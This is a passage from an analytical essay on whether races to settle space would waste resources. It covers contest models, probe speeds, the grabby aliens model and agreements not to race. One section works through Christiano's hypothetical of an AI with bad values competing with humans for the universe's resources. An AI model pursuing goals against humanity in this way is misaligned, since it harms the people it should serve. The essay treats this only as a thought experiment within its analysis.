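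In that model, two countries start with 60% and 40% of output and do not trade. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger country's share has risen to 86%. A delay is more damaging under these conditions than in the illustration above.

Forethought raises several objections. Countries that trade grow together, so a leader could outgrow the rest only if it had more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, although its share could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. The leader would also have to give up trade that made it richer in the short run. And if a bloc of countries outgrew everyone else, its weaker members might fear that the stronger ones would then outgrow them.

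The essay considers copying the most serious obstacle, because followers can imitate technologies that the leader has to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, and many of the first self-replicating robots might be built there. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort by the government. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs had replaced the people who know the secrets, and that a lead of a few months could then be enough even for a small nation.

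The research organisation RAND describes the same disagreement more generally. Some analysts expect rivals to erase an early lead in AI by copying and investing. Others think the leader could use AI to make its lead permanent. RAND notes that the two sides often rely on competing intuitions and have no shared way to tell a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

Space could make a lead permanent even if followers can copy the leader's technology. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controls the rest has an overwhelming advantage. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead, and it then takes 90% of the solar system's resources. Its share is still 90%, but followers who later master the same technology will find most of the resources already taken. *How to make the future better* makes the same argument about companies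 as well as countries, and adds that the leader might not need military force.

It is less clear whether a group with 60% of output could take far more than 60% of the resources, and Forethought leaves the question open. Other countries might foresee this and refuse to allow it, though the essay deliberately sets aside intervention by force. Being first would not by itself make a swarm of solar collectors secure. A rival could shade it by placing its own collectors closer to the Sun, unless the first group was able and willing to stop them.

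Ownership of other stars might be more durable. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer and go to whoever finds them, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins could keep that power indefinitely. Some groups might later sell or give away stars, but the first allocation would still very strongly influence the final one.

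A leader might also try to trap everyone else on Earth by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that this would be difficult. A rocket bound for deep space spends only about eight minutes in the most crowded orbits, and at present about one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision. Even if a chain of satellite collisions made those orbits 500,000 times as dangerous, about 78% of launches would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

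Deliberately launching fine debris could do more damage. The note estimates that around a million tons, in the worst sizes and at the worst altitudes, would stop conventional rockets unless engineers improved their shielding or their ability to avoid collisions. About 15,000 tons of human-made objects are in orbit now. The attacker would need to keep replacing the debris as it fell back to Earth, and would struggle to launch so much quickly or in secret. According to the note, the most worrying attacker would be one that had already built a self-sustaining base beyond Earth, since the debris would then hold back only its rivals.

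Today's space industry shows how much of a field an early leader can hold. According to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space*, the Starlink network has about two-thirds of all active satellites. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares the firms that dominate space launch with the chartered companies that once governed overseas territories. It argues that states avoid regulating such firms because they depend on them and compete with other states. Historically, reform tended to come only after a crisis and with heavy losses. But neither chartered companies nor satellite networks can copy themselves, so their history is weak evidence about a lead that doubles every year.

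## How much of the universe a race would burn

A group can be desperate to start a year earlier and still use up very little by racing, so knowing that it would lose a lot by waiting doesn't tell us how much a race would destroy. Wei Dai, whom Hanson thanked for comments on the 1998 paper, argued about this in 2026 with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Toby Ord and others in the LessWrong thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*.

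Dai was criticizing the idea of strategy-stealing. In the essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that an AI with bad values controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does, so humans would get 99% of the universe.

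In the symmetry argument, the universe is a fixed total, and one side loses exactly what the other gains. Dai thinks settling space is closer to a tragedy of the commons, because rivals can burn resources to get a larger share of what remains. Greenblatt called this "possible but pretty unlikely". He guessed that even rivals who never negotiated would burn only a small fraction of the resources, and he expected negotiation to be easy because few rivals would have locust values. He said he had not looked into the question seriously.

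### Dai's two-galaxy contest

Dai's model is a contest, which *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* defines as a game in which rivals expend effort to outcompete one another for a prize. Two players, A and B, each own half of Galaxy 1. They use part of it to compete for Galaxy 2, which they divide in proportion to what each has spent. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

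The first term is what A keeps of Galaxy 1, and the second is its share of Galaxy 2. Spending slightly more costs A one unit of Galaxy 1 for every b/(a + b)² units of Galaxy 2 that it gains. A therefore stops when

b/(a + b)² = 1.

B faces the same choice, so in equilibrium a = b. The condition becomes 1/(4a) = 1, which gives a = 0.25. Each player burns a quarter of a galaxy, keeps another quarter and wins half of Galaxy 2, ending with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to spend nothing and split Galaxy 2 evenly, each would have had a whole galaxy. Together they burn half of Galaxy 1, which is a quarter of the two galaxies combined.

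Neither player can safely hold back. If B spent only 0.01, A would do best to spend 0.09. A would then win 90% of Galaxy 2 and end up with 1.31 galaxies, leaving B with 0.59.

We can put Christiano's numbers into the same contest. Suppose the AI and the 99 human groups each own a hundredth of Galaxy 1. Each does best to burn 0.0099 of a galaxy, which is nearly all it has. The humans win 99% of Galaxy 2, as the symmetry argument predicts, but end up with only about one galaxy between them. If the humans act as a single group, they do best to burn 0.09 of a galaxy in total. The AI burns its whole hundredth and takes 10% of Galaxy 2, but the humans finish with 1.8 galaxies because the resources they save more than make up for their smaller share.

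The fraction burned also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is V galaxies, each of the two players wants to spend V/4, so they burn all of Galaxy 1 once V reaches 2. If the prize is ten galaxies, they still burn all of Galaxy 1, but that is only one galaxy in eleven, or 9%. Similarly, two groups in the solar system might burn nearly everything around them but only a tiny fraction of the total, unless they had to compete again with what they won.

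### More players and weaker returns

Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the share of a prize that contestants use up competing for it. We can see what drives it by adding players to Dai's contest and changing how much a player gains from extra effort. The results are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the relevant quantities for a race in space.

Let A's share of the prize be

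aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ),

where the exponent r measures the return on effort. Dai's contest has r = 1. Games with this formula are known as Tullock contests, after the economist Gordon Tullock. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoff of each of k players competing for a prize R as

R(1/k − r(k − 1)/k²).

Adding up the payoffs of all k players and subtracting the sum from R shows that they burn a fraction

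r(k − 1)/k

of the prize. If this formula gives 1 or more, they burn the equivalent of the whole prize.

| Exponent r | Share won by outspending one rival two to one | Fraction burned by 2 players | Fraction burned by 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Even an unlimited number of players burn no more than 10% when r is 0.1. Dai and Greenblatt could therefore disagree about the outcome even if they accept the same mathematics, because Greenblatt believes that extra effort gains very little.

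The share burned also depends on luck. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models a contest in which chance affects who wins and the resources a contestant burns grow with the square of its effort. The share burned then rises in proportion to the value of the prize, whereas in a Tullock contest the value makes no difference as long as the players have enough resources for their effort. The model also implies that doubling the spread of luck cuts the share burned to a quarter, because contestants try less hard when the result depends more on things they can't control.

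### What extra energy buys near the speed of light

Ord used to think that Hanson was probably right and that settlers who did not coordinate would squander most of a galaxy's resources. After looking into the question, he lowered his probability to about 30%. Hanson's papers never try to estimate the fraction lost, and Ord suspects most people who know of them have missed this because the title is so suggestive. The papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth of the resources.

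One of Ord's reasons for doubt is that speed gives severely diminishing returns. Light takes L years to cover L light years. A fast probe with a given γ, the factor that grows without limit near light speed, arrives later than light by about

L/(2γ²) years.

The energy needed to launch a probe is roughly proportional to γ. If the probe brakes with a perfect rocket, it must also weigh about 2γ times its payload, so the total mass and energy needed come to about 2γ² payloads. The lag behind light is then roughly

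L × m/M,

where m is the mass of the payload and M is the total mass used to build and launch the probe. Doubling the resources halves the lag. For Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram seed, on a flight of a million light years, the figures are:

| γ | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass used per probe | Arrival behind light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 0.2 kg | 155,000 years |
| 10 | 99.5% | 6 kg | 5,000 years |
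| 100 | 99.995% | 600 kg | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 99.99995% | 60 tonnes | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 99.9999995% | 6,000 tonnes | 2 days |

Going from 60 tonnes to 6,000 saves less than six months on a journey of a million years. The saving would hardly matter to an expander with no rivals, but in a race it could decide who gets the star. If two rival groups could time their arrivals perfectly, even a one-second lead would win the star, so each would have a reason to keep using more resources than the other.

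There is little reason to use more mass for speed once luck has a greater effect on when a probe arrives. If dust, repairs and searches for a landing site make arrival times vary by about a year, that limit is about 30 tonnes per probe. The Sun's mass, for comparison, is about 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. Heat may impose a lower limit. According to *Space races*, a metre-long cylinder with a cross-section of one square centimetre reaches the melting point of iron at a γ of 96, so such a probe would need only about 550 kg.

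Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion for the whole reachable universe, which he takes to contain about 10²² stars. The resources of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every one of them at 96% of light speed. He also considers a γ of 100 million, at which the cosmic background radiation would start to damage probes by creating particles. The solar system has enough resources for a launch at a γ of 2. A γ of 100 million would require settlers to harvest a region 464 times as wide, with about 100 million times the volume. They would therefore consume at most 100 million solar systems out of 10²², or one part in 100 trillion. Rockets for braking would increase this share greatly, but it would still be less than a millionth.

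All of this assumes that everyone aims for speed and sends a limited number of probes. Sandberg acknowledges that settlers could use up any amount of resources by sending enormous numbers of probes, and he identifies two situations in which that would be rational.

### Sending more ships

The first is a journey so dangerous that almost every probe is destroyed. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the expected number of fatal collisions per probe. If that number is three, about 20 probes are needed. If it is ten, about 22,000 are needed, and if it is thirty, about 10 trillion. Sandberg finds few cases between the extremes, so most targets would either need few spare probes or be out of reach in practice. Settlers could avoid many of the worst journeys by stopping to rebuild along the way.

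The other situation is the lottery between rivals whose probes have reached the speed limit, which is Dai's contest in another form. If A sends a probes and B sends b identical ones, A's chance of winning is

a/(a + b),

which is the formula with r = 1. Dai made the same point in the thread when another participant objected that adding more nines to 99.99% of light speed brings no meaningful advantage. Dai granted this but replied that settlers could still gain by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them.

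So a contest can burn half the prize even when physics makes extra speed nearly worthless. But the lottery assumes that any lead, however short, is enough to claim a star. With a billion probes on each side, the first arrivals would be very close together, and a group that landed a few minutes late might fight for the star.

A new colony is weakest just after landing, before it has built defences. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that settlers can hold what they have claimed, but a newly landed colony may not be able to. If a larger fleet's advantage in such battles is more than proportional to its size, r is greater than 1. At r = 2, even two rivals burn the whole value of the prize. Ord accepts that sending more and more spacecraft to win the battle for each young system could waste a great deal, though he doesn't know whether the argument works.

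Dai also mentions wars that could destroy large parts of the universe. The possibility of such a war means that the total is not fixed, and it gives a bargaining advantage to whoever can credibly threaten one. In another of his examples, value is lost without any fighting. A black hole's capacity to absorb disorder grows with the square of its mass, so one civilization that brought all its matter together could do more with it than two that each held half. If value grew with the square of mass, each half would be worth a quarter of the whole, and dividing the universe evenly would lose half its value. This scaling would also make both sides want the whole universe much more.

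### How quickly settlers can consume a star

Settlers in a race can burn only the resources they can turn into probes or energy in time. If arrival times vary by only a year, a probe launched a thousand years after its rivals has little chance of winning. This is why Ord thinks it matters that a star's long-term energy is hard to consume quickly.

The Sun turns about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year. If settlers captured all of it for 40 years, the time Armstrong and Sandberg once allowed for setting up a new base, they would use about three trillionths of the Sun's mass. Using a millionth would take 15 million years of full sunlight. By then they would have used about 0.15% of the light the Sun will ever emit. So a race could use all the starlight in a region while passing through and still leave nearly everything there.

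Dai answers that advanced settlers may not have to wait for stars to release their energy as light. He suggests feeding matter into small black holes, which physicists expect to give off heat called Hawking radiation. The smaller a black hole, the faster it evaporates. By Hawking's standard formula, a million-tonne black hole would turn all its mass into radiation in less than 3,000 years. Settlers would need about 2 × 10²¹ of these to consume the Sun, and nobody knows how to make one. If settlers could make them, the limit set by starlight would disappear, and they might burn most of one star to win the race to the next.

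How much a race would burn also depends on how many times the racers would have to compete. The participant who doubted the value of extra nines also argued that most matter lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies. A probe that stopped along the way to harvest much energy would probably fall too far behind the frontier to catch up.

Dai replied that this assumes either that probes can cross the universe in one flight or that settlers need millions or billions of years to harvest a star. If probes could instead fly only ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and that distance were 3 million light years, each flight would cover at most 30 million light years. Settlers would need more than 300 flights to get 10 billion light years from home, and the colonies in between would always have unclaimed galaxies within range. If rivals burned half of each galaxy to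 compete for the next, they would eventually lose nearly half of everything.

Ord thinks probes could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, and that this would be more efficient. So few hops would leave very few rounds of burning and little time for selection to produce locusts. He concedes that the number of hops is more of a problem between galaxies.

### Collecting matter in flight

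Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do nothing for most of their journey and copy themselves only after they arrive. A fleet that gathered matter and copied itself on the way could spread out before arrival and settle an entire galaxy at once, which could make up for a late start. Suppose an inert probe leaves for a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, and a self-copying fleet leaves 10,000 years later at the same speed. When the fleet arrives, the first probe's descendants can have spread at most 10,000 light years from their landing site. If they started at the galaxy's centre, they hold about 4% of its disc, and the fleet gets the rest.

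Such a fleet would waste most of the matter it harvested. Gas and stars along the route barely move compared with the fleet, so it must speed them up to take them along, and something else must carry equal momentum backward. Even with perfect technology, a fleet moving at 99% of light speed could bring along at most a fourteenth of the matter it harvested, and the rest would become backward-moving radiation. At 99.9%, it could keep only one part in 45. Later settlers would find it hard to use this radiation, so being first would be worth even more.

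Speeding up a given mass to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy as speeding it up to 99%, and saves about 9 million years on a trip of a billion light years. A fleet might lose that time if it had to turn aside to reach stars or stop to collect them, so a straight flight at 99% could arrive sooner than a winding one at 99.9%.

The idea is therefore a reason to expect a fleet to waste much of what it picks up, though it doesn't have to pick up much. A swarm of light seeds could cover a galaxy using a tiny fraction of the galaxy's mass. The total waste becomes large only if fleets compete on size as well as speed, for example because larger fleets win battles, or because the travellers want to run whole societies on board and do research that makes their ships faster.

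Ord thinks people know very little about this subject. He finds it plausible that uncoordinated settlement would be extremely wasteful and thinks this is well worth investigating, but he sees no strong argument either way.

### Homesteads and early arrivals

Some years before the thread, Dai had asked Hanson the narrower question of whether such races make settlers arrive too early. A professor had taught Dai that the Homestead Acts, which gave US public land to people who settled on it, caused a lot of waste by setting off a race to grab land. Dai thought unclaimed stars might be similar.

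Hanson agreed that a race for land makes people arrive too early. But early settlers also build things that help later ones, such as roads and towns, and a settler who ignores this benefit may come too late. Economists accept that both effects exist, and Hanson said it can be hard to tell which is larger in a real case. He found the cosmic commons easier to judge because his model includes little innovation or shared infrastructure to offset the race, so colonization looks too fast.

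That answer concerns timing more than quantity, since colonists who leave too early may still burn only a small part of what they found.

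## Racing alien civilizations: the grabby aliens model

Two groups that leave the same solar system compete for every star they aim at, while civilizations that start in different galaxies compete only once their frontiers meet. How much these civilizations hurry depends on how long they have before then. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of that time.

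In the grabby aliens model, a civilization is grabby if it expands at the same speed as all the others, visibly changes what it holds and stops only where it meets another. It need not have a common government. In the Foresight Institute's record of his talk, *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson explains that he does not assume a civilization is coherent. Its members could therefore be racing one another as well as the aliens.

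### Why humanity seems to have arrived early

The model begins with a puzzle about dates. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter suggested that intelligent life depends on several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within T years is proportional to

Tⁿ.

With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them all. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

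About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these longer-lived stars can support advanced life, most civilizations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

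Their explanation is that grabby civilizations set a deadline. Once these civilizations have filled the universe, no new one can arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must live before then. This explanation works whether or not life elsewhere followed a path like Earth's.

### How the three parameters are estimated

The first parameter is the power n. If all the hard steps happened in time, they should be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and using that gap instead of 1.1 gives more than twelve. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

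The second is the birth rate of grabby civilizations, which they estimate from today's date. They assume that humans have some chance of starting one within ten million years, and that our date is a typical one for a grabby civilization to start. The estimate doesn't depend on whether our descendants expand. They compare this to judging a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

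The third is the speed of expansion, which we can estimate from the fact that we see no alien territory. By the dates when grabby civilizations typically start, others already hold a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, their territories would look much larger in our sky than the full Moon. If they expand almost as fast as light, they arrive soon after they become visible, so few observers would live during the interval between. Ignoring the expansion of space, settlers from a billion light years away arrive a billion years after their light if they travel at 50% of light speed, but only 111 million years after it at 90%. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit our empty sky badly, and conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

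They then simulate the process by scattering possible starting points at random through space, drawing their dates from the power law, and deleting any that fall inside territory an earlier civilization has already reached. The results suggest that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

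### Speed without a race

None of this shows that competition makes civilizations hurry. The model's estimate of high speed is based on our seeing no alien civilizations, and it would be the same if every civilization travelled fast out of curiosity. The estimate also assumes that we would recognize alien territory if we saw it.

All civilizations in the model expand at the same speed, so none can gain by going faster or burning more resources. Hanson and colleagues expect a common speed partly because space is similar everywhere and competition pushes civilizations to expand faster. The point about competition comes from Hanson's 1998 argument about selection at the frontier, so the 2021 results aren't independent evidence for that argument.

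The model also doesn't specify whether civilizations fight or settle down peacefully when they meet. The figures for galaxies per civilization assume that each keeps the territory it held at that point.

### The annual cost of delay with alien rivals

We can still use the meeting times to estimate how much an expander would lose by waiting. The following illustrative calculation is not from the paper.

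Suppose two civilizations expand at the same speed and would meet after τ years. If one starts d years late, the other uses the extra time to advance, and they meet d/2 years later than they would have. By then the late civilization has been expanding for τ − d/2 years. Its radius is smaller by a fraction d/(2τ), and if it has similar rivals on every side, its volume is smaller by about three times that fraction. The annual cost of delay is therefore

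3/(2τ).

This gives a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ for a meeting in 200 million years and 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one in 2 billion, roughly 40 times and 4 times the rate for an expander with no rivals. At these rates, a promise of one unit a year forever would be worth about 130 million and 1.3 billion units, respectively. Alien rivals make an expander less patient, but still extremely patient by human standards.

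Hanson and colleagues also give the spread of meeting times in two versions of their model:

| Version of the model | Share of civilizations that meet a rival sooner | Years until meeting | Annual cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, half of light speed | 1% | 19 million | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| | 25% | 488 million | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | 75% | 2.2 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| n = 12, three-quarters of light speed | 1% | 6 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
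| | 25% | 188 million | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | 75% | 882 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even a civilization that will meet a rival in 6 million years loses only one part in 4 million of its territory by waiting a year to expand. If the meeting is 200 million years away, waiting a million years loses about 0.75% of the territory, and waiting 100 million years loses 58%. A civilization that waits 400 million years gets nothing, because the rival will have reached its home planet by then.

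In absolute terms, an expander with alien rivals loses less than the three galaxies a year that the lone expander loses, because it ends up with fewer galaxies. A civilization that ends up with at most 30 million galaxies loses at most about a fifth of a galaxy a year, even if it meets its rivals in only 200 million years.

The estimate ignores the expansion of space, and it overstates the loss for a civilization that has open space on some sides. A faster rival would raise the cost. If the rival's speed is u and the late starter's is v, the cost becomes

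3u/((u + v)τ),

so a rival that is twice as fast raises it from 1.5/τ to 2/τ.

The same geometry gives little reason to burn resources for extra speed. If both sides travel at 99% of light speed and one increases its speed to 99.9%, it needs about 3.5 times the launch energy, but its border moves outward by only about 0.45% and its volume grows by about 1.4%. The gain is small because rivals who start far apart each have a head start on everything near home.

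### Choosing how far to aim

A civilization that expects rivals might still want to send its first probes to the places it could otherwise lose. Nearby galaxies will probably be unclaimed when its settlers get there, but there are few of them. Distant galaxies are far more numerous, and somebody else may already hold them. *Space races* argues that the best targets lie in between, at a distance proportional to

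λ^(−1/3),

where λ measures how common expanding civilizations are. If they are eight times rarer, the best distance doubles. For a rough figure, suppose one expander arises per million galaxies, and use the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues adopt. Then λ^(−1/3) is about 800 million light years.

Sandberg describes λ as a rate per volume of space and time, but the cube root is correct only if λ is a density, the number of civilizations per unit volume of space. If new civilizations appear at a steady rate, the number whose settlers could have reached a given place after t years grows as t⁴, because the volume within range grows as t³ and the number of civilizations per unit volume grows as t. The natural distance then depends on the fourth root of the rate. If rivals are 10,000 times rarer, the best distance is 10 times larger, compared with about 22 times larger under the cube-root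 rule.

Nobody knows λ, so Sandberg also considers a civilization that treats every order of magnitude for it as equally likely. Its effort per light year of distance should be inversely proportional to the distance, so it should give targets between 100 and 200 million light years away the same priority as those between 1 and 2 billion.

If aliens are rare enough, there is no race, because the expansion of space keeps the civilizations apart. This happens when a sphere as large as the reachable universe contains, on average, less than about one rival. If d is the radius of that sphere, the condition is

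λ < 3/(4πd³).

Sandberg's printed formula has 4π/3 where this one has 3/(4π). This seems to be a slip, and it makes the threshold about 18 times too high. Below the correct threshold, an expander can usually ignore aliens when deciding when to leave.

### Olson's expanding bubbles

Hanson and colleagues describe their model as a modest variation on earlier ones by the physicist S. Jay Olson. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats the spread of life like the bubbles that form when a liquid boils. Civilizations appear at random, and each one grows as a sphere until it runs into others. If X is the average number of earlier civilizations whose settlers could have reached a given point by now, the share of space that is still unclaimed is

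e^(−X).

Olson's models can include civilizations with different speeds, so they can be used to study which kinds of behaviour gain territory. A civilization's volume grows with the cube of its speed, so each type's share depends on αv³, where α is how often the type appears and v is its speed. A type can therefore match the territory of one that appears a thousand times as often by travelling ten times as fast. In one of Olson's scenarios, a rare type that travels at 50% of light speed competes with a type 100,000 times as common that travels at 1%. The rare type would take about 56% of the territory if neither needed time to develop what it reached.

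Even without any evolution in how civilizations behave, fast ones end up holding much of the universe because slow ones cover less ground.

Prompt development can matter more than fast travel, however. Olson compares settlers who travel at 52% of light speed and take 100 million years to develop each region with others who travel at 50% and take 10 million. Ignoring the expansion of space, the faster settlers need about 2.35 billion years to make up for their slower development. They do better than the prompt settlers if they start early, when there is plenty of room, but worse if they start later, when space is crowded. Hanson and colleagues expect most meeting times to be shorter than 2.35 billion years, which would favour the prompt settlers.

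Olson's results also provide a check on the estimated loss from delay. In his default scenario, settlers travel at 50% of light speed and have already developed 88% of the universe. A civilization that appears very early ends up with several hundred times as much volume as one that appears today. If the factor is 300 and the dates are 6.25 billion years apart, the average loss is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. That comparison includes only latecomers who found unclaimed space to start in. Adding the risk that others take over a civilization's home while it waits raises the loss to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is within the range estimated from the meeting times.

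*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, puts the bubbles in Olson's models around a billion light years away.

### Whether there are any rivals

Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, notes that the models are also consistent with there being no expanding civilizations. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, makes the most detailed attempt to work out the odds. Cook assigns probabilities across a range of values for each parameter, rather than choosing a few values, and updates them on when humanity appeared, the age of our planet and the absence of visible aliens.

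Cook finds that whether expanders from Earth would meet rivals depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from all possible observers. This favours theories in which many civilizations like ours exist, and makes Cook almost certain that expanders from Earth would meet many rivals. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist, which favours theories in which our situation is typical. Under this assumption, Cook puts the chance that there are no grabby civilizations within our future reach at about 85%.

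Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the second kind of reasoning, yet they conclude that the aliens exist. Cook traces the disagreement to their deadline, which makes humanity's date more typical only for a narrow range of parameter values, and even then only weakly. A simpler way to make us typical is to suppose that there are few hard steps and that planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. If we knew that those planets could support advanced life, the self-sampling assumption would also favour the existence of alien rivals. A commenter on the post objected that small stars may offer life less energy and room, which would offset some of the advantage of their long lifetimes.

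Two of Cook's example worlds show how much an expander's share of space could depend on the number of rivals. In the first, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe. An expander from Earth would get about 0.1% of the region it could affect without rivals, still at least 100,000 galaxies. In the second, about 150 appear in each such volume, and the expander would get roughly half of that region.

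Cook suggests that people who want to maximize total welfare should give extra weight to worlds like the second, because their choices would affect more resources there. With this weighting, they should act as if a volume the size of the reachable universe contains around 40 grabby civilizations. That is enough for a race, but it would begin late and leave each civilization with a great deal of space.

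### The dispute over hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may not have been any hard steps. Carter's argument for them relies on humans having appeared fairly late in the period during which Earth can support life. If intelligent life normally evolved in much less time than that period, we should have appeared earlier, so Carter inferred that it normally takes much longer and that we were lucky.

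Mills and colleagues reply that complex cells, animals and humans may have been unable to appear earlier because each needed conditions at Earth's surface that took billions of years to develop. Once those conditions existed, each step might have followed fairly predictably. They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were improbable. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have disproved it.

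*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) defends the hard steps model. Watson acknowledges that slow environmental change could explain our late arrival, but argues that hard steps are also the simplest explanation for why we see no other intelligent life. If intelligence needs several lucky events, few planets will have it.

Without hard steps, the power law and the meeting times that Hanson and colleagues derive from it have no basis, but expanders could still fill the universe. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) criticizes the earlier models for depending on contestable assumptions and uses only a constant birth rate, a speed and a starting date. If expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, settlers travelling at 10% of light speed would hold half the universe today even if only one galaxy in a million had ever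 produced them. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

A universe that is half full is close to being completely full. By the formula e^(−X), raising the birth rate tenfold takes the claimed share from 50% to 99.9%. It might therefore seem a strange coincidence for us to live in between, but Kipping offers a reason to expect it. Suppose that civilizations like ours and expanders both become more common as the birth rate λ rises. The number of civilizations like ours that still exist is then proportional to

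λe^(−kλ),

where k is a constant that depends on the speed and the time available. This is largest when kλ = 1, which means that expanders have claimed 63% of the universe. Under the self-indication assumption, a universe of this kind is the likeliest place to find ourselves. The result is not far from the 40–50% that Hanson and colleagues reach by a different route.

Kipping doesn't measure the birth rate, so we can't use this model to work out when we would meet anyone. The model shows how few expanders a race would need, but it gives no reason to favor an estimate of 200 million years over a much later one.

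### Quiet expansion

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) offers a different criticism of the model, expecting advanced civilizations to spread through small machines that are hard to detect. Once AI can run a self-extending industry in space, sending probes to gather knowledge and preserve life takes few resources. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and probes at that speed could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. Ivliev thinks a strategic AI would keep their replication slow and controlled because runaway copying would be a serious risk.

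In a 2026 article that Ivliev cites, Sergey Popov goes further, arguing that civilizations may leave their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI might reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige or romance. Ivliev accepts that AI could change the motives, but argues that scientific observation and insurance against disaster would still be good reasons to expand.

Hanson and colleagues had already considered aliens whose territories look only subtly different from empty space. In that case we can no longer infer from our empty sky that they travel fast, and astronomers might find the borders as long, faint arcs. Fast aliens can also be hard to see. In one of Olson's scenarios, settlers travel at 94% of light speed and take 800 million years to develop what they reach. They have already developed 98.8% of the universe, but observers in only 2.5% of the remaining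 space could see any sign of them. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) likewise finds that a substantial part of the universe could be full while we can see nobody beyond the Milky Way.

Slower aliens would not necessarily give us more time. In the grabby aliens model, when civilizations meet doesn't depend on how fast they expand, because the model is fitted to the date at which humans appeared. If civilizations expand more slowly, they must be closer together to fit that date. Each would end up with fewer galaxies, but the fraction lost per year of delay would stay about the same.

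Ivliev argues that even quiet probes should have reached the solar system by now if an old civilization in our part of the Galaxy had been able to launch them. Nobody has found any, so Ivliev concludes that probably no such civilization arose there. If that is right, we may have no rivals nearby, though there could be some in distant galaxies whose probes are still on the way.

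## Agreements to stop a race before it starts

Two groups in one solar system can negotiate before either has launched a probe, whereas civilizations in different galaxies may learn of each other only when their frontiers are about to meet. If the two groups agree on who gets what, and each believes the other will comply, neither has to hurry. They may also save a lot of resources. In Dai's two-galaxy contest, each player would gain a quarter of a galaxy by agreeing not to race.

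Carlsmith is optimistic about stopping many of these races, because every side prefers an agreement to a race. The sides would need to make stable, credible commitments, and he hopes better technology will make that easier. Settlers with locust values would not join such an agreement, so he thinks others would have to prevent anyone from creating them or keep them from growing powerful. He is wary of this, because it requires a degree of control that could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

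### While reprisals still work

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson says the crucial era for coordination begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send later, better-equipped fleets to overrun anyone who leaves without permission.

Suppose a breakaway group leaves at 50% of light speed, and the government needs 20 years to build ships that reach 80%. The government's ships catch up 33 years after they set out, about 27 light years from home. If technology has matured and the two speeds are 99% and 99.9%, catching up after the same 20-year delay takes 2,200 years. If both sides have the same top speed, the pursuers never catch up in flight.

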